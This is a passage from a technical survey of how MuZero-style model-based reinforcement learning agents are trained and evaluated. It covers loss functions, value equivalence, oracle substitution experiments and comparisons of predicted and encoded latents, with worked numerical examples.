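Here π is the behaviour policy, which generated the data, and the subscript d means a root-mean-square over the states this policy visits. The constant κ comes from the smoothness assumption that the value error in any state is at most κ times the root-mean-square error over visited states. An agent that is accurate almost everywhere but very wrong about one rare position has a very large κ.

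The constant C can be large even in good conditions. It is about 490 when γ = 0.99, K = 5, n = 10 and κ is at its minimum of 1. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the model's error is below about 2.2.

A low enough loss implies a small error, but a high loss doesn't imply a large one, because the first step in deriving the bound drops the noise. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its loss stays at 0.25 however long training continues. An engineer can't tell from the plot whether a loss of 0.25 comes from this noise or from a real mistake. The bound also treats the encoder and the dynamics function as one model, so it couldn't separate their errors even if it were tight.

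The restriction to one policy also matters because the search is meant to find a better policy than the current one. As a partial remedy, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies with their value functions and added a value loss for each. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score on the 57 Atari games for a MuZero agent trained without a replay buffer.

The derivation also simplifies by treating the actions in an unroll as if the policy had chosen them inside the model. In training, the agent chose them in response to real states, and the model only replays them. This can make a large difference in a stochastic environment.

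### When the true model has the higher loss

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a two-step example. The loss is a simplified version of MuZero's with only the reward terms: start from a recorded state, replay the recorded actions in the model, and compare the predicted rewards with the real ones. The first action earns nothing and leads to one of three states, whichever action it is. The second action earns a reward that depends on the state:

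| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

In the true environment, the first action leads to A or C with equal probability. A false model predicts that it always leads to B. Both models have the correct rewards for each state, and the data come from random play.

Suppose the recorded second action is left. The real reward was 1 if the agent was in A and 0 if it was in C. The true model draws its own state at random, independently of what happened, so its prediction of 1 or 0 is wrong half the time and its expected squared error is 1/2. The false model always predicts 1/2, so it is always off by 1/2 and its expected squared error is 1/4. The errors are the same if the action is right. More data won't change this gap, because these are expected losses.

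Yet the false model undervalues the best policy, which goes left in A and right in C. This policy always earns 1, but in the false model it earns 1/2. In the earlier example with L, H and M, the less faithful model also had the lower loss, but it still gave the correct expected value.

The losses would also mislead an engineer about where the fault is. Both models predict the final reward perfectly when they start from the real second state. Their losses differ only when they unroll from the first state, which is where one would look for errors in the dynamics. An engineer who relied on these losses would therefore replace the correct dynamics with the false ones.

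Data from a good policy can make this worse. Suppose the agent goes left in A and right in C. Every recorded reward is 1, and a deterministic model can predict 1 after either action with zero loss. But this model also predicts 1 for a policy that always goes left, which actually earns 1/2. The error arises because each action in the data occurs only in the state where it earns 1, so the model can fit the rewards from the action alone.

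### Why one-step values can still be right

This seems to conflict with the previous section's theorem that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can match the expected value one step ahead in a random environment. Jiang's example has separate states, so it doesn't meet those conditions, but a deterministic model can still match the one-step value. Under the best policy, A and C are both worth 1, so the expected value after the first action is 1. A deterministic model predicts this value correctly by returning the latent of A.

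The theorem doesn't cover what happens when the planner continues from that latent. From A, the model predicts a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, but each action yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. These predictions give a reward loss of 1/2 on Jiang's data, compared with 1/4 for a latent that behaves like B.

MuZero's latents don't have to correspond to real states, so a third outcome is possible. Suppose the value targets describe the best policy while the rewards come from random play. MuZero can then learn a latent where the value head outputs 1 and the predicted reward for either action is 1/2. Both losses are then as low as a deterministic model can make them. A search that stops at this latent gives the correct value of 1, but a search one step deeper gives 1/2. The best policy earns the extra reward by choosing its action according to whether it is in A or C, and a single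 latent can't distinguish the two.

The error comes from using a deterministic g for a problem in which the agent must react to chance, not from a failure in training. Whether the error appears depends on the depth of the search.

### An error the data almost never expose

This difficulty does not arise in deterministic environments. There, with unlimited data from random play, the reward loss would eventually reveal any model that predicts wrong rewards, but Jiang's other counterexample shows that this can take a long time.

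The task lasts H steps, and at each step the agent chooses L or R. The true environment has only one state per step, so earlier choices have no effect. The last action earns 1 if it is L and 0 if it is R. In the false model, the state instead records every action so far. The model predicts the same final rewards, except that it predicts 100 if all H actions were R.

On any other sequence, the two models predict identical rewards. A random trajectory consists entirely of R with probability (1/2)^H. For H = 20, that is about one in a million, so 10,000 trajectories have about a 1% chance of including one. Until that sequence is sampled, the loss is exactly zero, and a planner using the model chooses R at every step because the predicted total reward is 100, when the actual total is 0.

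The data are adequate by the usual standard, since every action appears about half the time in every real state. That is enough for methods that fit the next state directly. Such a method would expose the false model on any trajectory that begins with R, because the model predicts a state that doesn't occur. The reward loss can expose it only if the whole sequence of actions appears in the data.

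Jiang adds that a latent model can make this mistake even if the data cover every real state, because its latents can record history that the environment's state does not retain. In that case, no real observation encodes to the all-R latents. The criterion in the previous section does not determine which component is to blame, because one could repair either g, so that it discards the history, or the reward prediction at the last of these latents.

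An agent that gathers its own data is safer than this example suggests. MuZero's search would favor the incorrectly predicted 100, so the agent would play R every time, and the next round of training would include the sequence. The danger is greater when the dataset is fixed, or when the search budget is too small to find the sequence during training but large enough to find it later.

### A family of losses

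Jiang's simplified loss has no value terms. In their 2025 paper, Voelcker and colleagues analyse those terms as one family with two settings: m, the number of steps the model imagines, and b, the number of further real steps in the target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{m,b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(V(\hat{x}^{(m)}) - \big[\mathcal{T}^b_\pi V_{\text{tar}}\big](x^{(m)})\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the model's state after m steps, $x^{(m)}$ is the real one, and $V_{\text{tar}}$ is a separate copy of the value function that supplies the targets. In practice, real samples stand in for the exact Bellman update.

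They call a loss calibrated if minimising it never selects a wrong answer when the right one is available. The right answer for a model is one that gives the correct expected value, and for a value function it is the correct Bellman update in each state. Their results depend on whether the learned model is deterministic or random, and not on whether the environment is:

| Method | m | b | Deterministic model | Random model |
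|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning, which trains values on real states without a model | 0 | 1 or more | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| IterVAML, which trains only the model | 1 or more | 0 | Calibrated | Uncalibrated, but correctable |
| MuZero, which trains both | 1 or more | 1 or more | Calibrated | Uncalibrated for values |

The variance term from the previous section causes the problem with random models. Voelcker and colleagues correct for it by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. A similar problem in ordinary value learning is hard to fix because the correction needs a second sample from the environment. Here the second sample comes from the model, which can produce as many as needed.

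The correction removes a bias against the true model but gives no reason to prefer it. In Jiang's two-step example, it would lower the true model's loss from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as the false model's. For a model that predicts L or H when the truth is M, it lowers the loss from 25 to 0. Because the corrected loss is a better measure of value equivalence, it can't distinguish between models that are value-equivalent for the current values.

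### Wrong values from true transitions

Voelcker and colleagues also prove that MuZero's way of learning values stays biased under oracle substitution, where the true environment replaces the learned model.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state L, worth 0, or state H, worth 10. The true model draws its outcome independently of the one in the recorded game. When the model draws H, the training target therefore comes from H half the time and from L the other half, and the same is true when it draws L. The average target is 5 in both cases, so a value function trained only on this loss learns 5 for both states.

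MuZero's loss also includes step 0, where the value head evaluates the real state and the target is for that same state. If the two terms have equal weight, the learned values are 2.5 and 7.5, which is better but still wrong. The bias depends on how much values vary between the possible next states, and it is zero if they all have the same value.

The substitution rules out the transitions as the source of the error. The error would appear in the value head, which outputs 7.5 for a state worth 10, but that network has learned exactly the output that minimizes its loss. The cause is the training rule, which compares a prediction about one outcome with a target from another. A scheme that attributes all error to the encoder, the dynamics function and the heads has no category for this cause. Correcting the variance doesn't fully solve the problem, because it only makes the average over L and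 H right. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the values with a separate temporal-difference loss.

### Tests on small random problems

*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, tested this attribution on 16 small generated problems with 50 states each. It measured how well different methods learned the values of a fixed policy. In one version, each state had ten possible successors, one with probability 1/2 and the rest sharing the remainder. With a model large enough to represent the environment, MuZero's value error was 2.55, compared with 0.0017 for IterVAML. In the deterministic version, MuZero's error was 0.0048 and IterVAML's was 0.0023.

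They then kept MuZero's model loss but replaced its rule for learning values with temporal-difference learning on the model's predictions, and the gap almost disappeared. This is much stronger evidence that the value-learning rule was at fault than any loss curve could provide. The test used tables of values instead of neural networks, so they had to adapt MuZero's loss slightly.

The 2025 paper repeated the comparison on 1,000 random problems. The corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error except in nearly deterministic environments, where it made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even there, because the models began training with predictions random enough to bias the values. This fits the theory that the bias comes from the model's randomness rather than the environment's.

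In a 2023 experiment with neural networks, Voelcker and colleagues added random noise to the actions of a simulated humanoid learning to run. With strong noise, an agent using MuZero's loss did no better than a baseline with no value-based model loss, while an IterVAML agent's performance fell less. They presented this as a practical consequence of the bias, but the proof can't fully explain the drop because it assumes a random model. These agents had deterministic models, which the 2025 table lists as calibrated even in random environments.

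### Continuous control and auxiliary losses

The 2025 experiments with neural networks covered seven simulated tasks, three with a humanoid and four with a dog. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved stochastic models on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's mistakes.

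The loss curves were a poor guide to these results. With the MuZero-style loss, correction made a large difference to performance, but value-aware error grew only slightly more in the uncorrected agents than in the corrected ones. With the IterVAML-style loss, correction made the model's predictions noticeably more random but did not clearly change the loss.

All these agents also had an auxiliary loss that pulled the predicted latent towards the encoding of the next observation. When Voelcker and colleagues removed either the value-aware loss or the auxiliary loss, the agents failed completely on the humanoid tasks. If we measured each loss's contribution by the drop in performance when it is removed, each would get credit for the entire result, and the shares would add up to 200%.

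The two losses can also conflict. For a deterministic model in a random environment, the best prediction under the auxiliary loss is the average of the possible next latents. Suppose L and H are equally likely, encode to −1 and 1, and have values 0 and 10. If the value head outputs 2 at the average latent, 0, then the auxiliary loss is lowest at a latent worth 2, while the value loss is lowest at one worth 5. The two agree in general only if the value head is affine in the latent. Otherwise g learns a compromise, and its remaining value error depends on the weights on the two losses. An engineer could mistake that error for a lack of capacity or training in g.

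Jiang also points out that a high latent-prediction loss can mean either a bad model or a good model of something unpredictable. How unpredictable the target is depends on the encoder, which determines what g has to predict.

### Where cost prediction is enough

Losses of MuZero's type provably work in one classical setting, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. There, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, the controller sees only noisy linear measurements, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for fixed-length tasks whose dynamics may change over time, a method that learns its latent states by predicting costs finds a near-optimal controller from a finite amount of data.

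The second part of the work covers tasks that continue indefinitely under fixed dynamics. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse two methods. One fits the latent dynamics directly to the next encoded latent. The other, closer to MuZero, learns them by predicting future costs. With either method, the gap to the optimal controller shrinks in proportion to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the length of a single recorded trajectory. The proof requires a stable system in which random actions can reach every direction of the state and both the measurements and the costs eventually reveal every direction.

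These conditions remove the problems in Jiang's examples. Noise adds a constant to the expected cost, which the method estimates separately, but doesn't change the best controller, so a noise-free latent model is enough for planning. The costs also constrain the latent far more than game scores do. In suitable coordinates, the expected cost over the next few steps is the squared length of the latent plus a constant. Predicting this cost therefore determines the latent up to a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances, whereas MuZero's loss allows any invertible relabelling.

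Even this small freedom can cause an error that belongs to no single component. Suppose the correct next latent is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. The encoder is correct, but the dynamics function returns its outputs in coordinates rotated by a quarter turn, so it gives (4, −3). The squared length is still 25, and the one-step cost prediction is perfect. Suppose that, without further control, the true dynamics then halve the first coordinate and set the second to zero. The correct latent becomes (1.5, 0), with a squared length of 2.25, but the model starts from (4, −3) and gets a squared length of 4. Rotating the encoder to match the dynamics function's outputs wouldn't fix this by itself, because the dynamics function still takes inputs in the original coordinates.

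Tian and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment. The encoder and the dynamics function can each be correct up to a rotation and still fail when used together. One remedy is to predict costs several steps ahead, as MuZero does, but this is much harder to analyze, and their proof doesn't cover it. Their algorithm instead fits a matrix that maps each predicted latent onto the encoder's latent for the observation that actually followed. They needed this comparison between predicted and encoded latents, which MuZero's loss omits, to guarantee that cost prediction works.

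## Testing predictions against the real environment

A MuZero model and its environment share no states, but both accept actions as input and return rewards. An experimenter can therefore give them the same actions from the same starting point and compare the rewards. The labelling of the latents doesn't matter because the comparison uses only rewards. Jinke He and colleagues built their test of MuZero's model on this idea, in a study first posted in 2023 and published in its final version at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2024.

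### The same actions in both

Take a real moment t and a sequence of H actions, $a^1, \ldots, a^H$. The environment responds with real rewards u, and their discounted sum is

$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k}$$

The model encodes the situation once and then unrolls g with the same actions. Its predicted rewards r have the discounted sum

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1} r^k$$

The error for the sequence is $|v - \hat{v}|$. Both sums stop after H steps and add no value estimate at the end, so a bad value head can't affect the result.

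Here is an invented three-step sequence with γ = 0.9:

| Step | Real reward | Predicted reward | Discount | Discounted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Discounted sum | 2.62 | 2.26 | | −0.36 |

The error in the sum is 0.36, which is smaller than the model's error at each of the last two steps because the errors partly cancel. Only the sum matters for value equivalence, but someone looking for the cause of a failure should also keep the separate rewards.

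To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average over the sequences it might produce. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in the real state where it takes it:

$$\Pr(a^1, \ldots, a^H \mid s_t, \pi) = \prod_{k=1}^{H} \pi(a^k \mid s_{t+k-1})$$

The policy's error is then the absolute value of the average difference:

$$\text{error}_H(\pi) = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[v - \hat{v}\big]\Big|$$

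Errors can also cancel between sequences, because the absolute value is outside the average. Suppose a second sequence has a true sum of 2.30 and a predicted sum of 2.66, which is 0.36 too high. The model then has zero error when evaluating a policy that takes each sequence half the time. But it can't be used to improve that policy, because a planner choosing between the two sequences will pick the second, even though the first is better by 0.32.

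In a stochastic environment, replaying the policy's actions in the model would cause the same problem as in Jiang's two-step example. He et al. avoided it by using only deterministic, fully observable environments, where the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues used three such environments. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, and they used a version without randomness. The third was the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps each, 30 on Lunar Lander for 1 million, and 20 on Breakout for 500,000, and saved the networks during training. For Breakout they used the code of EfficientZero, a later variant of MuZero, with its additions to MuZero switched off.

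They began with the easiest case, the policy that had collected the training data, which is the policy of the full agent, including search. At states the agent had visited, they compared true and predicted values over horizons up to the number of steps the model was unrolled in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew with the horizon, so the models were not fully value-equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

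How much this error matters depends on the scale of the rewards. *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes a version of the study, reports an error of 0.25 over ten steps in Cart Pole at the end of training. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so ten such steps are worth about 9.87 after discounting, and the model is off by about 2.5%. An error of this size fails a strict test of value equivalence, but it could be small enough for many planners.

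The next experiment covered every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, giving 256 sequences in each. For each state, He and colleagues ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them, then averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's policy became more deterministic.

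The natural explanation for the higher error on unlikely actions is that the model has seen few examples of them. At least in Cart Pole, the error on familiar sequences may also be low partly because they are easier to predict. A good agent keeps the pole up, so its usual sequences earn a reward of 1 at every step, and a model that always predicted 1 would have no error on them. In the sequences the agent avoids, the pole falls, and the model has to predict when the rewards stop. The ranking doesn't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require comparing sequences that are equally hard to predict but differ in how often the agent took them.

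### Judging a policy the agent has yet to learn

Most unlikely sequences are simply bad play, so errors on them may not matter much. A better agent's sequences do matter, because planning is supposed to find them. He and colleagues therefore took the model from one point in training and tested it on the policy that the same agent had at another point. The dissertation gives these errors for the earliest and latest saved networks:

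| | Earliest model, earliest policy | Earliest model, final policy | Final model, final policy | Final model, earliest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 10 steps | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Lunar Lander, 10 steps | 17.74 | 20.12 | 8.26 | 10.46 |
| Breakout, 5 steps | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.288 | 0.316 |

Each model was tested at the states its own agent visited, so the two errors of the same model can be compared, but the errors of different models can't. For instance, the final Breakout model has a larger error than the earliest one, but it isn't necessarily a worse model.

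In all three environments, the earliest model is less accurate for the final policy than for its own. He and colleagues infer from this that searching deeper in the model won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The argument is plausible, but it assumes the model undervalues the better policy, and an absolute error doesn't show whether the estimate is too low or too high. If the model overvalued the policy, the search might find it more easily. In Breakout the difference is tiny, which He and colleagues attribute to the short horizon, since five steps give two policies little chance to earn different rewards.

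He and colleagues saved five networks per environment, 15 in total, and 14 of them were most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. The exception, in Cart Pole, missed by only 0.01. But when they extended the test to 50 steps, every model in Cart Pole and Breakout had its lowest error for the *earliest* policy. The final Breakout model, for example, had an error of 2.115 for that policy and 2.825 for its own.

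A likely reason is that the earliest policy is bad. It drops the pole or misses the ball, so it earns little over 50 steps and there is less reward to mispredict. The raw error therefore depends on how much reward a policy earns as well as on how accurate the model is for that policy. The early models are still clearly worse at predicting good policies at this horizon. In Cart Pole, the earliest model's error rises from 6.36 for its own policy to 22.66 for the final one, out of a possible 46.5 or so.

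### Swapping the whole model

An error in predicted reward matters to the agent only if it leads to worse decisions. Measuring this requires planning with the learned model and then with the true one. MuZero's ordinary search can't be used directly with the true model because it relies on f, which takes only latents as input.

He and colleagues removed the need for the value head by estimating each new node's value from the rewards of random play, as Monte Carlo tree search did before researchers combined it with value networks. They also used a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. With both changes, the search never calls f. It only sends actions and receives rewards, and it can identify each node by the actions that led there. Either the simulator or the learned model can supply those rewards, so an experimenter can swap one for the other without translating any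 state into a latent.

The experiment tested four versions of the search, pairing either the learned or the true model with either the policy prior or a uniform prior. It also tested the policy prior without search.

The two versions with a uniform prior make the cleanest comparison. The versions with the policy prior need a latent at every node as input to the prior. When the simulator supplies the transitions, that latent can come from encoding each simulated state or from running g alongside the simulator. Encoding each state would improve the prior as well as the model, which makes the comparison less clean.

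Unguided search did badly with the learned model. In Cart Pole, it worked to some degree after some training, but it needed more simulations than the same search with the true model and never reached the same returns. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

The learned model was more useful when the search used the policy prior. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with the learned model beat playing from the prior alone when given enough simulations, though searching with the true model improved on the prior by much more. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search with the learned model, but it never did better than the prior alone.

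The full Breakout agent, which uses its value head at the leaves, plays much better with search than from the prior alone. This advantage disappears when random play replaces the value head. Much of the apparent benefit of planning with the model may therefore come from the value head, as He and colleagues had warned it might.

### How hard the test is on the model

The model probably does less harm in a normal MuZero agent than the complete failures suggest. Replacing the value head with random play is a good way to exclude the value head's errors, but it also makes the model predict the results of random actions, which it never has to do in normal use. Random actions mostly produce unlikely sequences, where the model's errors are largest.

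The test also unrolls the model much further than training did. To limit the cost, He and colleagues capped the planning horizon at 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout:

| | Steps unrolled in training | Longest plan in the test | Unguided search with the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 10 | 16 | Partly works |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 128 | Fails |
| Breakout | 5 | 32 | Fails |

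The search failed in the two environments where it went more than six times beyond the training range, and partly worked in the one where it went only 1.6 times beyond. But the three environments also differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish that the horizon was the cause. Repeating the Lunar Lander test with a horizon of 10 would help test this, although the true model might also fail, since ten steps are seldom enough to see whether a landing succeeds.

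### What the swap can attribute

If the true model does much better than the learned one in the same unguided search, the difference can't come from the value head or the policy prior, because the search uses neither.

Testing predictions against the real environment can't separate errors in the encoder, the dynamics function and the reward function. He's dissertation uses "learned model" for the dynamics and reward functions, but every prediction in these experiments begins with a latent from the encoder, so the simulator replaces all three at once.

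Errors at different horizons only weakly indicate which part of the model is at fault. Small one-step errors suggest that h and the reward prediction are adequate for immediate rewards in familiar situations. Growth in the error over later steps is as ambiguous as it is in the training losses. Splitting the model's error further requires replacing its latents during the rollout with encodings of real observations.

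### How the policy prior hides errors

The gap between search guided by the prior and unguided search was larger with the learned model than with the true one in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. More simulations quickly closed the gap with the true model but not with the learned one. If the prior only saved time, more simulations should have made up for its absence. He and colleagues suggest that the prior also keeps the search away from actions that the model gets wrong.

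For example, suppose the search formula ranks two actions, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Action A is worth 0.5, and the model predicts 0.5. Action B is worth 0.2, but the agent has almost never tried it, and the model predicts 0.9. Unvisited actions start with a value of 0, and the search happens to try A first.

With a uniform prior, each action has a probability of 0.5. After two visits to A, the formula gives A a score of about 0.80 and B about 0.88, so the search selects B on the third simulation, which returns 0.9. Most of the later simulations also go to B. The agent plays B and earns 0.2.

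If the prior is instead 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, B's score is still only about 0.09 after 50 simulations, while A's is above 0.5. The search won't try B until it has run about 1,600 simulations. The agent therefore plays A and earns 0.5, even though its model has the same error as before.

If the agent always plays the action with the most visits after 50 simulations, it earns:

| | Learned model | True model | Gain from replacing the model |
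|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Policy prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Oracle substitution attributes a loss of 0.3 to the model in one case and no loss in the other. Neither number is the model's real share, because the loss occurs only when the model is wrong about B and the search tries B. One could equally attribute the loss to the missing prior, since restoring the prior recovers the same 0.3.

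The prior can also hide the benefit of a better model. Suppose B is really worth 0.9 but the model predicts 0.2. The guided search ignores B whichever model it uses, so replacing the model again gains nothing, but this time the agent would get 0.4 more by choosing B. An engineer would have to weaken the prior before the swap could reveal the error.

This may help explain why Hamrick and colleagues found little benefit from putting the simulator into trained MuZero agents, while He and colleagues found a large benefit. Hamrick and colleagues kept the learned policy and value, which limit how much the search depends on the model. The two studies also used different environments and agents, so it's hard to say how much of the difference this explains.

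Some direct evidence suggests that the policy prior steers the search towards trajectories that the model predicts more accurately. He et al. took Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps and measured the model's error on the trajectories that the search simulated. The errors were smaller with the policy prior than with a uniform prior, and the search's visits stayed closer to the actions that the policy prior favoured. They report this check for only one environment and one point in training. Breakout would have been a more demanding test, because removing the prior there did not hurt the learned model more than the true one.

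For attribution, it seems best to report the gain from replacing the model both with and without the prior. The gain with the prior measures how much the model's errors reduce the agent's performance in normal play. The gain without the prior is closer to a measure of the model itself, but it includes errors about actions the agent would never consider.

### Later work and limits

The planning test seems to have no published replication as of late 2026, although He, Moerland and colleagues have released the code for both sets of experiments. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) supports part of the result using different methods. It reconstructed observations from latents and checked how well unrolled latents matched encoded ones in 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. It found that the dynamics network becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, but that MuZero still plays well,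 in part because errors can average out inside the search tree.

In a June 2025 dissertation, He speculates that the model may help the agent mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and less through planning itself. He also warns that in systems trained end to end, assuming what a single component does is difficult and often misleading. The experiments are consistent with the speculation but can't confirm it, because they only measured how well the model predicts and supports search.

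He et al. limit their conclusions to MuZero and say in particular that these findings may not apply to agents with auxiliary losses. They expect that losses for reconstructing observations, or for keeping unrolled latents consistent with encoded ones, could help a model generalise when data are scarce. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025) tested both kinds of loss in three Atari games but compared only scores, which can't be used to tell whether the model's predictions improved.

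## Comparing predicted latents with encoded observations

To separate the encoder's errors from those of the dynamics function, an experimenter needs a reference for the predicted latents partway through a rollout. The best one available is the re-encoded latent, which the encoder produces from the observation the agent receives after taking k real actions.

Encoding the observations through time $t+k$ gives $z_{t+k}^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_{t+k})$. This latent describes the same moment as the unrolled latent $z_t^k$, but also uses the $k$ newest observations. Comparing the two requires only a log of ordinary play. Both come from the same agent, so they share one labelling of the latent space.

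### The same targets for different vectors

MuZero's loss connects the two latents indirectly, through shared value and policy targets. The targets for time t + k apply to the predicted latent at step k when training unrolls from time t, and to the re-encoded latent at step 0 when training starts from time t + k. A low loss therefore means that the heads give similar outputs for both latents, but the vectors themselves can be far apart.

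Suppose a latent has two numbers, and the value head multiplies the first by 5 and ignores the second. The re-encoded latent is (1, 0), with a value of 5. An unrolled latent of (1, 3) is 3 away from it but has the same value. An unrolled latent of (1.2, 0) is only 0.2 away but has a value of 6, so only the smaller gap misleads the planner.

The larger gap could still cause errors later if g uses the second number to compute the next latent. A fuller comparison would run both latents through g with the same further actions and compare the rewards, values and policies at each step. If these match for every action sequence the search might try, the gap does not affect the agent's play.

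If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but not necessarily the one from the unrolled latent, because the re-encoded latent is still the agent's own estimate. If the head outputs 6 for the unrolled latent and 5 for the re-encoded one, the true value might be 6, and checking this requires real rewards.

Even in planners that use latent distances, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* split the squared latent error into an offset shared by all candidate plans from one start and a part that differs between plans. The offset was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the part that differs between plans improved their ranking more than correcting the offset did.

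### When agreement proves little

Two latents can agree because they contain the same error. If h fails to encode an enemy in the corner of the screen in both the first and later frames, g predicts a future without the enemy, and the gap may be zero while the values estimated from both latents are far too high. A small gap shows that g predicts h's output, which is useful only if that output contains the information needed to estimate value.

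The extreme case is collapse, in which every observation gets the same latent and the gap is zero everywhere. Models trained on latent prediction error risk collapse, and *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that there is no obvious theoretical reason why reducing that error should produce meaningful latents.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* includes a demonstration with LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding model that keeps its latents spread out with a second loss. Without that loss, the prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, and planning got much worse:

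| Task | Success with the second loss | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single training run and 50 episodes, but the drops are large.

MuZero has no latent prediction loss, so it has no such incentive to collapse, and its heads need different latents to predict different values. Its unrolled and re-encoded latents can still agree for uninteresting reasons. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero-style agents, measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At the start of training, it was already 0.78 in tic-tac-toe, 0.88 in Pong and 0.91 in Lunar Lander. It later rose to 0.99 in Pong and 0.97 in Lunar Lander, but fell to 0.66 in tic-tac-toe.

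Cosine similarity can start high even for unrelated latents, because MuZero scales the numbers in each latent to lie between 0 and 1, and two long vectors of random numbers in that range have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A score of 0.8 therefore means little without a baseline score for latents from unrelated moments.

### Diverging paths in MuZero

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) seem to have been the first to report the gap in trained MuZero agents, in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained small agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is just the car's position and velocity. For their main plots, they projected latents of four numbers into three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

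De Vries and colleagues took a successful run and plotted it twice in latent space. One path showed the encoding of every observation. The other started from the first encoding and unrolled g with the same actions. The two paths separated, and the unrolled path seemed to lie in a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly across experiments and training runs.

These are plots of projections, and they show only where the vectors lie, with no comparison of the heads' outputs along the two paths. But another of their experiments suggests that the gap did little harm over short distances. They "blindfolded" agents by showing them a real observation only once every so many steps. Every agent still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. So the plain MuZero agents could act well from latents that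 g had produced, even where those latents were far from the encodings. (This test used a single training run of each agent.)

De Vries and colleagues nevertheless saw the gap as wasteful, because whatever the heads learn about encoded latents may not carry over to unrolled ones. They tried two additional losses, where d is a new decoder network:

$$\ell^{\text{contrastive}} = \sum_k \big\lVert h(o_{t+k}) - z_t^k \big\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \ell^{\text{decoder}} = \sum_k \big\lVert o_{t+k} - d(z_t^k) \big\rVert^2$$

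The contrastive loss pulls each unrolled latent towards the re-encoded one. It updates only the unrolled latents, not the encodings of the later observations, to avoid trivial solutions. The decoder loss trains the unrolled latents to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision* (Scholz, Weber and colleagues, 2021) proposed a similar pair of losses for MuZero in the same month.

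In Mountain Car, both losses brought the paths closer together, and the contrastive loss had the larger effect. Both also sped up learning across ten repetitions, though plain MuZero eventually reached the same performance. One agent with the contrastive loss solved the task even with 200 steps between observations, the length of a whole episode. In Cart Pole, neither loss clearly helped, and plain MuZero solved the task about 75% of the time.

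The faster learning doesn't prove that the gap had been slowing MuZero down. Mountain Car gives the agent almost no reward signal until it first reaches the goal, so any loss that teaches the networks about the environment could help early on. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the benefit is greatest when rewards are rare.

### Faithful models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned the comparison into a formal standard. Let F be the environment's true transition function, and let e(s) be the latent that the encoder gives when the environment is in state s. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions:

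$$g(e(s), a) = e(F(s,a)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

$$e(s) \neq e(s') \quad \text{whenever } s \neq s'$$

The first condition, equivariance, means that acting in the real environment and then encoding the result gives the same latent as encoding first and then applying g. The second condition, injectivity, means that no two states share a latent. Injectivity excludes collapsed models, which satisfy equivariance perfectly.

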